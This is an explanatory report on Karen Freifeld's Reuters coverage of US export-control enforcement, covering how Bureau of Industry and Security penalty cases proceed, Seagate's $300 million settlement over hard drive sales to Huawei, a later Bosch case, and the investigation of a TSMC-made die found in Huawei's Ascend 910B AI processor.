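# Karen Freifeld's reporting on US enforcement cases over chips and Huawei

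## Karen Freifeld's work and how US export penalties are decided

Karen Freifeld is a correspondent for the news agency Reuters who covers US export controls, the rules on which foreign buyers may receive which American technology. She has reported on several companies that were penalized or investigated over Chinese customers. Seagate paid a $300 million penalty for selling hard drives to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, came under investigation over a chip that was found in a Huawei processor. Cadence, which makes tools for designing chips, pleaded guilty over sales to a Chinese military university.

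Freifeld also covers subjects other than chips and Huawei. The Japan Times, which carries Reuters articles, lists pieces under her name going back to September 2021, when she analysed whether a Huawei executive's admissions would help US prosecutors. She covered Donald Trump's legal fights in 2022 and the sentencing of his company's former finance chief in 2023. In May 2026 The Daily Signal ran her report on protests outside an immigrant detention centre in Newark. But chips and China are the most common subjects on the Japan Times list. In September 2022 she reported that the Biden administration was about to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking tools to China, and the rules came out that October. In spring 2025 she reported that Trump officials were considering changes to Biden's rule on AI chip exports, and later that they would rescind it.

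Freifeld's earlier reporting on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows the kind of story she became known for. In 2017 ZTE admitted illegally shipping American equipment to Iran. Its settlement with the US government included a seven-year ban on its access to American exports, suspended as long as ZTE kept to the terms. In April 2018 the government concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and put the ban into effect. ZTE depended on American parts and soon stopped its main operations. In early June Freifeld reported, citing unnamed sources, that ZTE had signed a preliminary deal to lift the ban, with a $1 billion fine and another $400 million held in escrow against future violations. Later that week the Commerce Department announced a settlement with the same two sums.

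### What the rules forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine which goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which buyers and uses. BIS changes them often. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule scheduled for publication on 19 November 2026, restricted chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. It also formally removed the Biden-era AI chip regulation whose end Freifeld had reported eighteen months before.

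One of BIS's main instruments is the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive items covered by the EAR unless the supplier has a licence, which BIS usually refuses. In a speech published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement, said that Chinese parties were on the list because several government agencies had together found that they were involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or posed a significant risk of it. Nearly 600 Chinese parties were on the list by then. Companies can still sell items that fall outside the EAR to a listed buyer without asking BIS.

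BIS put Huawei and dozens of its affiliates on the list in May 2019. Its stated grounds included a federal indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions on Iran. From then on, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher, anyone sending the listed Huawei companies an item subject to the EAR needed a licence. That left a large gap, because a factory in Asia could make a product with little or no American content and sell it to Huawei without a licence.

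BIS addressed that gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. The version it issued for Huawei in August 2020 has two conditions. The seller must know that a listed Huawei company is a party to the transaction, and the item must come from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself the direct product of certain controlled American technology or software.

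An invented case illustrates the second condition. A factory in Malaysia makes a storage device with no American parts, but an essential machine on its production line is the direct product of controlled American technology. If the factory knowingly sells the device to a listed Huawei company, it needs a US licence. It could sell the same device to an unlisted buyer without triggering this version of the rule.

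"Know" has a broader meaning under the EAR than in everyday speech, because it includes being aware that something is highly probable. Other terms are unclear. In its note on the Seagate case, Simpson Thacher complained that there was no clear guidance on when something counts as a "direct product", and that it can be hard to tell which machine is a "major component" of a plant.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) automatically extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones, a change Freifeld also covered. It then suspended that extension from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025).

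### How a case proceeds, and who can see it

Part 766 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's EAR sets out the procedure for civil cases. Most of what happens before a settlement is not public.

1. The inquiry (normally secret). The Office of Export Enforcement, BIS's investigative arm, looks into a possible violation, sometimes because the company itself has come forward. By law BIS can demand records and issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents. If the evidence is thin or the breach minor, the office may close the matter with no action or a warning letter.
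2. The proposed charging letter (normally secret). If investigators think a penalty is due, they can send the company a draft of the violations they intend to allege. Axelrod said in his 2022 speech that these letters "are not public" and that they let the two sides negotiate before BIS files anything.
3. The reply and the negotiation (normally secret). The company answers the allegations, and its lawyers bargain with the government over the facts, the charges and the price.
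4. The settlement (public). The two sides submit an agreement and an order to the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, whose signature closes the case. No judge has to approve it, and neither side can appeal or reopen it. The proposed charging letter then becomes available along with the agreement and the order.
5. The formal charging letter, if there is no settlement (public). BIS files its complaint with an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside the government. The company has 30 days to answer, and if it stays silent the judge must treat the allegations as true.

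The regulations set a 30-day deadline for responding to a formal charging letter. That deadline is often mentioned for proposed charging letters too, but at that stage BIS commits only to giving the company "an opportunity to respond". Any 30-day period for a proposed letter is a matter of practice, and the two sides can keep talking for much longer.

Formal charging letters also used to be confidential until the case was over. BIS changed that in June 2022 with a rule announced in its *Commerce Revises Russia And Belarus Export Controls*. Axelrod justified the change by saying that secrecy had given companies too little reason to settle quickly. Now a company that refuses to settle can expect the accusations to appear on a government website.

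When a case settles early, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction. If talks fail, it reserves the right to bring every charge the facts support, and the fine can exceed what the settlement guidelines would give. A company therefore has good reasons to settle before the case becomes public, and many outsiders will first hear of it when the order comes out. A reporter can break the news before then, but it has to come from somebody involved or from the company, which may mention a subpoena in its reports to investors.

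### Civil fines and criminal charges

BIS handles only civil cases. It can refer a matter to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. A company can face both civil and criminal cases over the same exports, and settling with BIS does not end a criminal investigation.

The main legal difference between criminal and civil penalties is intent. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, a crime requires that the person acted "willfully", which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The punishment is a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A civil penalty doesn't require proof of willfulness, so a company that misread the rules in good faith can still be liable. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out in a 2016 rule that this lets it bring civil cases in a much wider variety of circumstances.

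A company's state of mind can still matter in civil cases. Some prohibitions, including the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule, have knowledge as one of their conditions. State of mind also affects the size of the fine. BIS treats recklessness, concealment and the involvement of senior managers as reasons to seek a larger fine, along with harm to national security. It seeks a smaller one if the company stopped the sales promptly, reported itself or improved its controls.

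The maximum civil fine for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000 in 2018, and inflation adjustments have since raised it to $374,474, the figure given in *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations. The sum did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had stopped publication of the price data needed for the calculation, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026).

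Suppose a company sells $10 million of goods to a listed buyer without a licence, in ten shipments of $1 million each. Twice the value of each shipment is $2 million, well above the fixed sum, so with one violation per shipment the maximum penalty is $20 million. If the company had split the same sales into 100 shipments of $100,000, twice the value of each would be only $200,000. The fixed sum would then apply, and the maximum would rise to about $37.4 million. The fixed sum applies to transactions worth less than $187,237. In cases about expensive chips or bulk orders, doubling the total sales usually gives the correct maximum.

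The formula sets a maximum, and a settlement can be far below it. A penalty figure in a news report, such as the $1 billion or more that Freifeld reported TSMC could face, may be the most the law allows, the government's opening demand or a sum close to agreement, and these amounts can differ greatly.

BIS can also bar a company from taking part in American exports. It often imposes the ban but suspends it, as it did with ZTE in 2017, so that the ban takes effect only if the company breaks the settlement. For a manufacturer that relies on American parts or software, the threat of a ban can matter more than the fine.

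### What "people familiar with the matter" means

Stories about the secret stages of a case usually cite "sources" or "people familiar with the matter". *Standards & Values*, Reuters' published rules for journalists, doesn't define the second phrase, but it does set requirements for the sourcing behind it. The phrase could refer to a government official, a company executive, an outside lawyer or someone briefed by one of them.

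Reuters lets its reporters use unnamed sources for information of market or public interest that nobody will provide on the record. Reporters must give as much detail about a source as they can, weigh the source's track record, position and motive, and cross-check the information where possible. They may not write "sources" when they have only one. A story based on a single unnamed source needs special authorisation, and the source must be someone Reuters trusts who has direct knowledge of the situation. A supervisor with a legitimate editorial reason can ask the reporter who the source is.

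In The Japan Times, the headlines on two of Freifeld's TSMC stories from autumn 2024 end in "source says", while the April 2025 headline on the possible penalty ends in "sources say". The later story therefore had at least two sources. That is only limited reassurance, because both could have read the same document or heard the same briefing.

This kind of sourcing is most reliable for facts that an insider would know directly, such as that BIS has sent a letter, that talks are under way, or that a draft contains a certain number. It is much less reliable on how a negotiation will end, because the participants don't know that yet. It also can't establish that a company broke the law. Reuters tells its journalists not to present allegations as fact or charges as a sign of guilt. It also bars them from putting their opinions into news stories, so Freifeld's articles don't show what she thinks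 of export controls.

Readers can rarely tell why an anonymous source talked to a reporter. In its 2008 handbook, Reuters called anonymous sources "the weakest sources" and urged reporters to ask why a person was talking to them. In a penalty case, nearly everyone who knows the facts has a stake in the outcome. An official might want to show that the government is tough, and a company might want investors to get used to a large penalty before it becomes final.

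When a case ends in a settlement, readers can check the earlier report against the order and the proposed charging letter, which show what BIS alleged and what the company agreed to pay. But if investigators drop the matter or send a warning letter, the regulations do not require BIS to publish anything, so an accurate report may never be officially confirmed.

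## Seagate's $300 million penalty for selling hard drives to Huawei

Only three companies make hard disk drives, the spinning-disk storage common in data centres: Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. When BIS extended its controls on foreign-made goods for Huawei in August 2020, Western Digital and Toshiba stopped supplying the company, but Seagate continued. At an investor conference on 14 September 2020, Seagate's finance chief said "I don't see any particular restriction for us", but added that the company was still finishing its assessment. Within days Seagate was Huawei's only source of hard drives.

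The fullest account of the next twelve months is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*, which closed the case in April 2023 and quotes Seagate's internal emails. In December 2020 Seagate and Huawei signed a three-year agreement that called Seagate "Huawei's strategic supplier" and gave it priority over other suppliers, although no other supplier of hard drives was left. Their business had been under $400 million in 2019, and a Huawei executive wrote that it was about to pass $600 million in 2020. In March 2021 Huawei committed to buying at least 5.2 million drives that year.

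Seagate struggled to make enough drives, and one senior manager explained that it had cut an American customer's allocation "to support China". To finance Huawei's purchases, Seagate also approved temporary credit lines totaling more than $1 billion between January and September 2021. It approved one of these, for $350 million, within minutes of the request. The sales ended around 29 September 2021. BIS counted 7.4 million drives worth about $1.1 billion and charged 429 violations.

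### The Senate report

Stock analysts wrote about Seagate's choice, and in March 2021 The Washington Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating. That May Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked all three manufacturers how they interpreted the rule. Seagate declined to say. It did tell the committee's Republican staff that it had no licence for the drives and had stopped shipping them. The staff then published a report in October 2021 concluding that the company had "likely violated" the rule.

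The staff argued that hard drives contain chips, that the rule covered those chips, and that the drive makers' main chip suppliers had themselves stopped selling to Huawei. BIS later used a different legal argument. The staff also cited a warning in Seagate's annual report that regulators might not accept its reading of export rules, and took it as a sign that Seagate doubted its own position. This is weak evidence, because companies routinely put such warnings in annual reports. The staff also said they had evidence of a possible plan to resume shipments through a restructured Huawei subsidiary, but BIS did not allege this in its order.

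Their harshest claim was that Seagate knowingly broke the rule because it had calculated that a monopoly would earn it more than any penalty would cost. They also blamed BIS for not making the rule's scope clear, but an unclear rule would make it harder to show that Seagate knew it was breaking it.

### Freifeld's two reports

BIS sent Seagate a proposed charging letter on 29 August 2022. Seagate disclosed the letter in a Securities and Exchange Commission filing on 26 October but did not name the customer. Karen Freifeld identified it as Huawei in the Reuters story *Exclusive-U.S. alleges Seagate broke export rules to sell Huawei hard drives* (2022), citing a single source familiar with the situation. Seagate's shares fell 11 per cent that morning, though the company had released its quarterly results at the same time.

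Anyone who had read the Senate report could have guessed that the customer was Huawei. The legal argument was the more valuable part of the story, and the source explained both sides of it months before BIS published anything. The source also knew when Seagate had replied to the letter and that the company hoped to make its case at an upcoming meeting. That suggests the source was someone on or near the company's side, although an official could have known the same things.

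The order later confirmed the story's account of the customer, the dates and the point in dispute. The source said that Seagate made the drives in China and Thailand, but BIS listed manufacturing sites in six countries, including Northern Ireland and the United States. The source was probably counting only the last stage of production, and Seagate and BIS disagreed about whether to count only that stage.

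Freifeld's report of the settlement, on 19 April 2023, is harder to call a scoop. Investing.com's copy of *Seagate to pay $300 million penalty* (2023) has the word "exclusive" in its web address and a time stamp of 4:32 p.m. MLex, a regulatory news service, posted the official statement as *Seagate Technology fined $300 million by US* (2023) at 22:09 GMT, or 6:09 p.m. in Washington. If Investing.com's time stamp is in Eastern time, Freifeld published about an hour and a half before MLex. That doesn't show she published before BIS, because BIS's press release has a date but no time.

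Freifeld's story relied on the government's announcement and used no unnamed sources. Even the shorter, earlier version attributes the news to the Commerce Department, quotes Matthew Axelrod's prepared statement and cites the order, which Axelrod had signed at 8:11 that morning. Reuters may still have published before the press release went out, perhaps because the department had given her the documents early.

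### The last stage or the whole process

Seagate and BIS disagreed over the rule's condition that the plant, or a "major component" of it, come from controlled American technology. Freifeld's source said in 2022 that Seagate did not consider its drives the direct product of American semiconductor technology or of equipment derived from it. BIS counted such equipment if Seagate had used it to make any component of the drive, however early in the process. In the order, BIS said Seagate had wrongly looked at "only the last stage" of its manufacturing.

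A hard drive stores data on coated disks, and Seagate used a laser system from an unnamed supplier to scan the disks for tiny pits, bumps and particles. The scanner added nothing to the drive, but it was the direct product of American technology in a category that the rule lists. BIS had written in its August 2020 notice that any such equipment "involved in any of the production stages is considered essential", and it treats essential equipment as a major component of the plant. Under the EAR, inspection and testing are stages of production, so scanning a bare disk, well before final assembly, was enough to make the finished drive require a licence.

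BIS had a second argument that did not depend on testing. Seagate also used another supplier's machines to etch and coat the parts that become a drive's read-write heads, and those machines came from the same category of American technology. The drives would therefore have fallen under the rule even if inspection equipment had not counted, unless one ignored everything before final assembly.

Because Seagate settled, no judge ruled on BIS's reading of the rule. Several law firms thought the rule left room for doubt. Arnold & Porter (2023) pointed out that the regulations alone do not make clear how far down the production chain the rule applies. Orrick's *$300 Million Seagate Export Control Penalty Shows New, Aggressive China-Trade Enforcement* (2023) stressed that the equipment that brought the drives under the rule was only lightly controlled.

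Those complaints about the drafting are fair, but they become a weaker defence for Seagate over time. The sentence about "any of the production stages" was in the notice from the start, and both competitors had stopped selling to Huawei. On 27 January 2021, the supplier of the etching machines wrote to Seagate that its equipment was made with the listed technology. The supplier added that using the equipment in production, inspection or testing could trigger the licence requirement for Huawei, but Seagate kept shipping for another eight months.

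### What Seagate admitted

TipRanks' *Seagate reaches resolution with U.S. Department of Commerce division* reprinted a statement in which chief executive Dave Mosley said that, at the time of the sales, "we believed we complied with all relevant export control laws." Yet in the settlement Seagate admitted the conduct BIS had alleged and promised not to dispute or deny the allegations publicly, even indirectly.

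Seagate's admission and Mosley's statement are compatible. Seagate admitted that it had made the sales without a licence and that the rule had required one, while Mosley was talking about what the company believed when it made them. BIS's finding that Seagate "incorrectly interpreted" the rule is consistent with either an honest mistake or a convenient one, and the order does not settle which it was.

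The settlement has three main terms:

- **The fine.** Seagate pays $15 million a quarter for five years, from October 2023 to July 2028. Thirteen instalments, or $195 million, had come due by the end of October 2026. If Seagate misses one, BIS can demand the rest at once.
- **Three audits.** An outside consultant had to check Seagate's compliance with the foreign direct product rules for 2021 to 2023. Seagate audits itself for the years 2024 to 2026, and all the results go to BIS.
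- **A suspended denial order.** If Seagate fails to pay or to deliver an audit, BIS can bar it for five years from dealing in anything subject to the EAR. If Seagate complies, the threat lapses after five years.

In return BIS agreed to bring no further administrative case over the same sales.

### How large the fine was

BIS called the penalty the largest standalone administrative penalty in its history, meaning one without a parallel criminal case. It came to about 27 per cent of the sales. The legal maximum was twice the value of each transaction, or about $2.2 billion in total, so Seagate paid roughly a seventh of the maximum.

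The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not explain in the order how it arrived at $300 million. Its only public justification is in its press release, *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023), which puts the fine at more than twice the estimated net profit on the sales, implying a profit of less than $150 million. If the estimate is right, the fine left Seagate with a loss on the Huawei business, and any bet of the kind the Senate staff suspected failed. But BIS did not publish its calculation, and the estimate may leave out benefits such as the market share Seagate gained.

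Lawyers who wrote about the case were more interested in why the fine was so high. Simpson Thacher thought a significant reason was probably that BIS believed Seagate had repeatedly ignored red flags.

Investors also sued Seagate, alleging that it had hidden the fact that its sales to Huawei broke the export ban. Bloomberg Law's *Seagate Reaches $175 Million Investor Settlement on Huawei Sales* (2026) reported that Seagate had agreed to pay $175 million to settle the case, subject to court approval. Together with the $300 million penalty, the settlement would bring the total to $475 million, or 43 per cent of the value of the sales.

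### Bosch, three years later

In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security settled another case under the same rule, with the German engineering group Bosch. Two Bosch subsidiaries had sold Huawei about $72 million of sensors and car software without a licence, according to the bureau's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026).

In August 2020 a compliance employee in Germany emailed Bosch's sensor business that the new rule did not affect products with less than 25 per cent American content. The employee had confused the rule with a different test, based on what a product contains rather than how it was made. Bosch relied on the email for four years, while one supplier after another warned it. BIS applied the rule at least as broadly as it had against Seagate. For the software, it treated a set of microcontrollers that Bosch used for testing as the "major component" of the plant.

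| | Seagate (2023) | Bosch (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to Huawei | about $1.1 billion | about $72 million |
| Period | August 2020 to September 2021 | September 2020 to September 2024 |
| Violations | 429 | 109 |
| Penalty | $300 million | $36.2 million |
| Share of the sales | 27% | 50% |
| Share of twice the sales | 14% | 25% |
| Multiple of profit | more than 2 (net profit, BIS estimate) | about 3.2 (pre-tax profit) |
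| Other terms | three audits, suspended five-year ban | possible one-year ban if Bosch does not pay |

One would expect Bosch to have the lower percentage, because self-reporting normally lowers a fine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in its press release, *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), that Bosch had reported itself and cooperated. BIS did not credit Seagate with doing either. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described the Bosch fine as a mitigated penalty for mistakes that were not willful.

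Bosch's clearest reward was avoiding a criminal case, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) declined to bring in a letter to the company's lawyers. The department cited Bosch's self-disclosure, its cooperation, the 66 people it had added to its compliance staff and the BIS fine. Bosch had to give up its $11.4 million pre-tax profit on the sales, but the two agencies credited each other's payments, so the total stayed at $36.2 million.

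BIS does not explain the different ratio in the Bosch order. Bosch's fine is almost exactly half the sales, which looks like the result of a formula, but BIS gives none. Profit margins don't account for the difference. Bosch's fine was a higher multiple of profit than Seagate's, even though Bosch's profit figure is before tax, which makes the multiple smaller than a net figure would. Bosch went on selling for much longer and was not given the audits or the suspended ban, and either fact might have raised its fine. At Bosch's rate, Seagate would have owed about $552 million.

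The Seagate case was one of the warnings that Bosch missed. In June 2023, a prospective chip supplier told Bosch's sensor business that its chips could not go to Huawei without a licence, and described the $300 million penalty Seagate had received two months earlier. A Bosch compliance employee attributed this to the supplier's "internal policy". The head of the sensor business concluded that the supplier was unsuitable, and the sales to Huawei continued until September 2024.

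## The TSMC-made chip in Huawei's AI processor and the possible $1 billion penalty

Seagate and Bosch knew Huawei was their customer. TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020, and the US investigation concerns a chip TSMC made for another Chinese company, Sophgo.

TSMC is a foundry, so it manufactures chips that other companies design and sells none under its own name. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. A foundry builds many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Each copy, once cut out, is a die, and one processor package may hold several dies. Huawei's Ascend 910B, a processor for running large AI models, is built this way. Other firms often do the packaging, so a foundry may never see the product that contains its die.

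### From the teardown to the Entity List

In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm that takes electronic products apart, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's 910B. The 910B was then probably the most advanced AI chip that a Chinese company was mass-producing.

Freifeld was one of several reporters who covered the story as it emerged that October. The Information, a technology news site, had already reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had made chips for Huawei, according to SiliconANGLE's *TSMC notifies US of potential attempt to make Huawei chip* (2024). TSMC said on 21 October that it had itself contacted the department and was "not aware of" being under investigation.

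The next day, Freifeld (2024) explained that contact in *Exclusive-TSMC told US of chip in Huawei device after TechInsights finding*. Citing one source, she reported that TechInsights had told TSMC about the die before publishing, and that TSMC had notified the department a couple of weeks earlier. In the fuller version in The Japan Times (2024), a second source identified the product as the 910B. The Financial Times also reported TSMC's notice that day, and Bloomberg reported the TechInsights finding.

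On 24 October, Reuters reported from Taipei that TSMC had suspended shipments to a customer, citing a Taiwanese official. Business Standard's copy of the story, *TSMC suspends chip supply to customer after finding it in Huawei product* (2024), has no byline, so there is no good reason to credit it to Freifeld. Taiwan's economy ministry told AFP that the customer had been with TSMC since before the 2020 controls took effect and had received nothing since 11 October, according to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024).

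Freifeld and her Reuters colleague Fanny Potkin then identified the customer as Sophgo, a chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining equipment. Citing two sources, *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor* (Freifeld and Potkin, 2024) reported that Sophgo had ordered chips matching the one in the 910B. Sophgo said it had complied with all laws and had never had any business relationship with Huawei. Reuters could not determine how the chip had reached Huawei's processor, according to the copy in The Edge Malaysia. The match is good evidence that Huawei had dies of the design Sophgo ordered, but it doesn't show who supplied them or what Sophgo knew.

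In November, Freifeld and Potkin reported in another exclusive, *Exclusive-US ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips*, this time citing a single source, that the Commerce Department had sent TSMC a letter about its Chinese customers. The letter ordered TSMC to stop shipping them certain advanced chips from the following Monday. The order covered chips for AI accelerators and graphics processors with designs of 7 nanometres or more advanced. The number names a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer. In January 2025, BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List.

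### The April 2025 report

Freifeld (2025) reported on 8 April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle the investigation (*TSMC could face US$1 billion or more fine from US probe*). Two people who were not authorised to speak publicly told her that the Commerce Department had been investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, and that the figure came from the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions.

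Freifeld wrote that there had been no public action against TSMC, and that Reuters could not determine how the Trump administration would proceed or when the matter would end. She described what a proposed charging letter usually contains but did not report that BIS had sent one. The Commerce Department declined to comment. TSMC's spokesperson, Nina Kao, said the company was committed to complying with the law, had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and was cooperating with the department. TSMC's US-traded shares had been up nearly 3 per cent but lost that gain after the story came out.

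It is fairly certain that there was an investigation, since TSMC acknowledged that it was cooperating. The size of the penalty was much less certain, and there was political pressure in both directions. Jeffrey Kessler, who had just taken charge of US export controls, had told senators in February that reports of TSMC chips going to Huawei were "a huge concern". But TSMC had promised in March to invest another $100 billion in the United States, and Washington and Taipei were about to renegotiate their trading relationship.

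### Should TSMC have refused the order?

Freifeld described two restrictions on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which are subject to US rules because they use American technology. TSMC could not make chips for Huawei, and it could not make certain advanced chips for any customer in China without a US licence.

TSMC's defence depends partly on which restriction BIS applies. Under the Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule, BIS would have to show that TSMC knew, in the EAR's broad sense, that Huawei was a party to the transaction. The other restriction depends on how powerful the chip was and where the customer was based, so if the die was over the limit, BIS might have a case even if TSMC never suspected Huawei was involved.

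Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, made an argument to Freifeld that fits this second restriction. Because the chip was designed for AI applications, he said, TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, especially given the risk that the chips could be diverted to a company like Huawei. Separately from the two unnamed sources, he estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and had "likely" ended up with Huawei.

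TSMC set out its side in its annual reports, starting with the *2024 Annual Report*, published ten days after Freifeld's story. The company argued that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its chips and for what, so it could not fully ensure that nobody diverted them. It also disclosed that it had told the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 about a possible diversion. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) covered the report as a warning to investors.

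A year later TSMC added a second argument. It wrote that export controls often depend on a chip's features or performance, which foundries "may not be able to verify" independently. It acknowledged that it could be found in violation if a customer's product turned out to need a licence and lacked one. The addition reads almost like an answer to Heim, although TSMC did not mention him or Sophgo.

The argument about end use is reasonable because a foundry cannot follow every die after it leaves the factory. The argument about performance is harder to accept for this chip. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, Anton Shilov pointed out that the die contained tens of billions of transistors and came from a little-known company affiliated with a maker of bitcoin-mining hardware. He thought this should probably have alarmed TSMC, even though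 a foundry can't tell who originally developed a design.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants stricter enforcement, but his letter to Kessler offers TSMC some support. He wrote that before 2025 Chinese companies "could simply lie to TSMC" about a chip's specifications and its final user (House Select Committee on China, 2026). If Sophgo lied in this way, TSMC could ask for a smaller fine. It could also point out that it notified the authorities itself, though only after TechInsights had found the die.

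### Twice $500 million

Moolenaar's letter of 6 August 2026 also contains a figure that seems to corroborate Freifeld's report of a possible $1 billion penalty. He wrote that TSMC had produced roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, which is about half that amount.

Moolenaar's footnote attributes the $500 million to a post by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, about one of Huawei's AI computing systems, not to BIS or TSMC. He does not explain how the firm arrived at the figure, and his next sentence, that TSMC "now faces a potential $1 billion penalty", has no footnote. The $500 million is half the reported fine, which suggests that Freifeld's sources had a similar volume of business in mind, but only if SemiAnalysis estimated the sales independently and nobody got the figure by halving the fine.

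Dividing $500 million by Heim's estimate of nearly three million chips gives about $170 per die. Both the sales figure and the chip count are outsiders' estimates, and BIS would use the actual value of each transaction. The sources' phrase "or more" implies sales above $500 million, since the maximum penalty at that amount would be exactly $1 billion.

Even a perfect match would confirm only the legal maximum, and BIS settled for far less with both Seagate and Bosch. If TSMC's sales were $500 million, a fine at Seagate's rate of 27 per cent of sales would be about $136 million, and one at Bosch's rate of 50 per cent would be about $250 million. BIS would have to impose the maximum to reach $1 billion, and Freifeld's report doesn't establish that it planned to.

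### How the possible fine hardened

Some later accounts were less careful. Tom's Hardware ran a headline saying that TSMC "faces $1 billion US fine", although the article begins by saying that TSMC "may be hit" with one and notes that there had been no official action. Shilov also wrote that TSMC had supplied Huawei "unknowingly", which Freifeld had not reported, and that the size of the fine appeared to reveal how many chips Huawei had obtained. That last inference is risky because a sales estimate based on the fine can't then serve as independent evidence for the fine.

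Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited the report by name in a July 2026 letter to Kessler published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She used it, along with another Reuters story, to support the statement that Huawei had used "an intermediary shell entity" to order potentially millions of chips from TSMC. She did not mention the penalty. But Freifeld had not called Sophgo a shell, and had reported the company's denial of any business relationship with Huawei.

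Neither BIS nor TSMC had announced a penalty by early December 2026, and Moolenaar was still calling it "potential" in August. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC said that it had been cooperating with the authorities' requests for information since October 2024, and it listed a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding. The lack of any other listing is weak evidence about the investigation, because a company might not count an inquiry without formal charges as a legal proceeding.

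A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) on 16 November is stronger evidence that TSMC had not been fined. The departments boasted of record penalties in export cases but did not mention TSMC. A $1 billion fine would have been more than three times what Seagate paid, so they would hardly have left it out. The investigation may still be open, or BIS may have closed it without an announcement.

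### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

The case had a clearer effect on the rules. On 16 January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Instead of simply accepting a customer's description, a foundry must now presume that any chip made with a process of roughly 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The same presumption applies to companies that package and test chips.

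In *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarised three ways to overcome the presumption. One was for designers that BIS had approved, and another involved approved packaging companies. The third was for "authorised" designers, a temporary status for companies that met certain criteria. These designers faced extra checks, including quarterly reporting, according to *BIS implements additional due diligence measures* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Under this system, TSMC would have had to treat an order like Sophgo's as restricted from the start, whatever Sophgo said about the chip.

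A weakness of the rule, however, was that it required foundries to presume a chip was of a restricted type but left other regulations to determine whether that type needed a licence for a particular country. One of these was the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era regulation on AI chip exports, which BIS had issued a day earlier. It extended the licence requirement to the whole world. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced, in what the law firm Pillsbury noted was a press release, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it.

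Warren argued in her letter that the announcement had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the licence requirement that made it work. Moolenaar thought the announcement had only created an ambiguity that foundries could exploit. He wrote that many companies seemed to treat the requirement as still in force and that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC had followed the rule throughout. Both wanted BIS to state its position clearly.

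BIS had given mixed signals about the foundry rule. In April 2026 it extended a deadline under the rule to the end of the year, which suggests it still considered the rule in effect. But its guidance that May and June did not address the foundry question. Warren pointed out that BIS had first posted the June document under a filename beginning with "fdd-faqs", an apparent reference to the rule, and later renamed it. Kessler testified in July that a manufacturer supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls, but according to Warren, he did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement.

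The Sophgo affair is only loosely comparable to the disputed gap, although both letters argue that the gap invites a repeat of it. Sophgo was based in China, and TSMC already needed a licence to make certain advanced chips for Chinese customers. The gap concerned designers outside China that might secretly be working for a Chinese company. That risk was real. In early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, TSMC cut off PowerAIR, a customer in Singapore, after an internal investigation raised concerns about possible export violations.

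BIS resolved the main question with the rule on overseas data centres that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made advanced chips. It also narrowed the ways a foundry can overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

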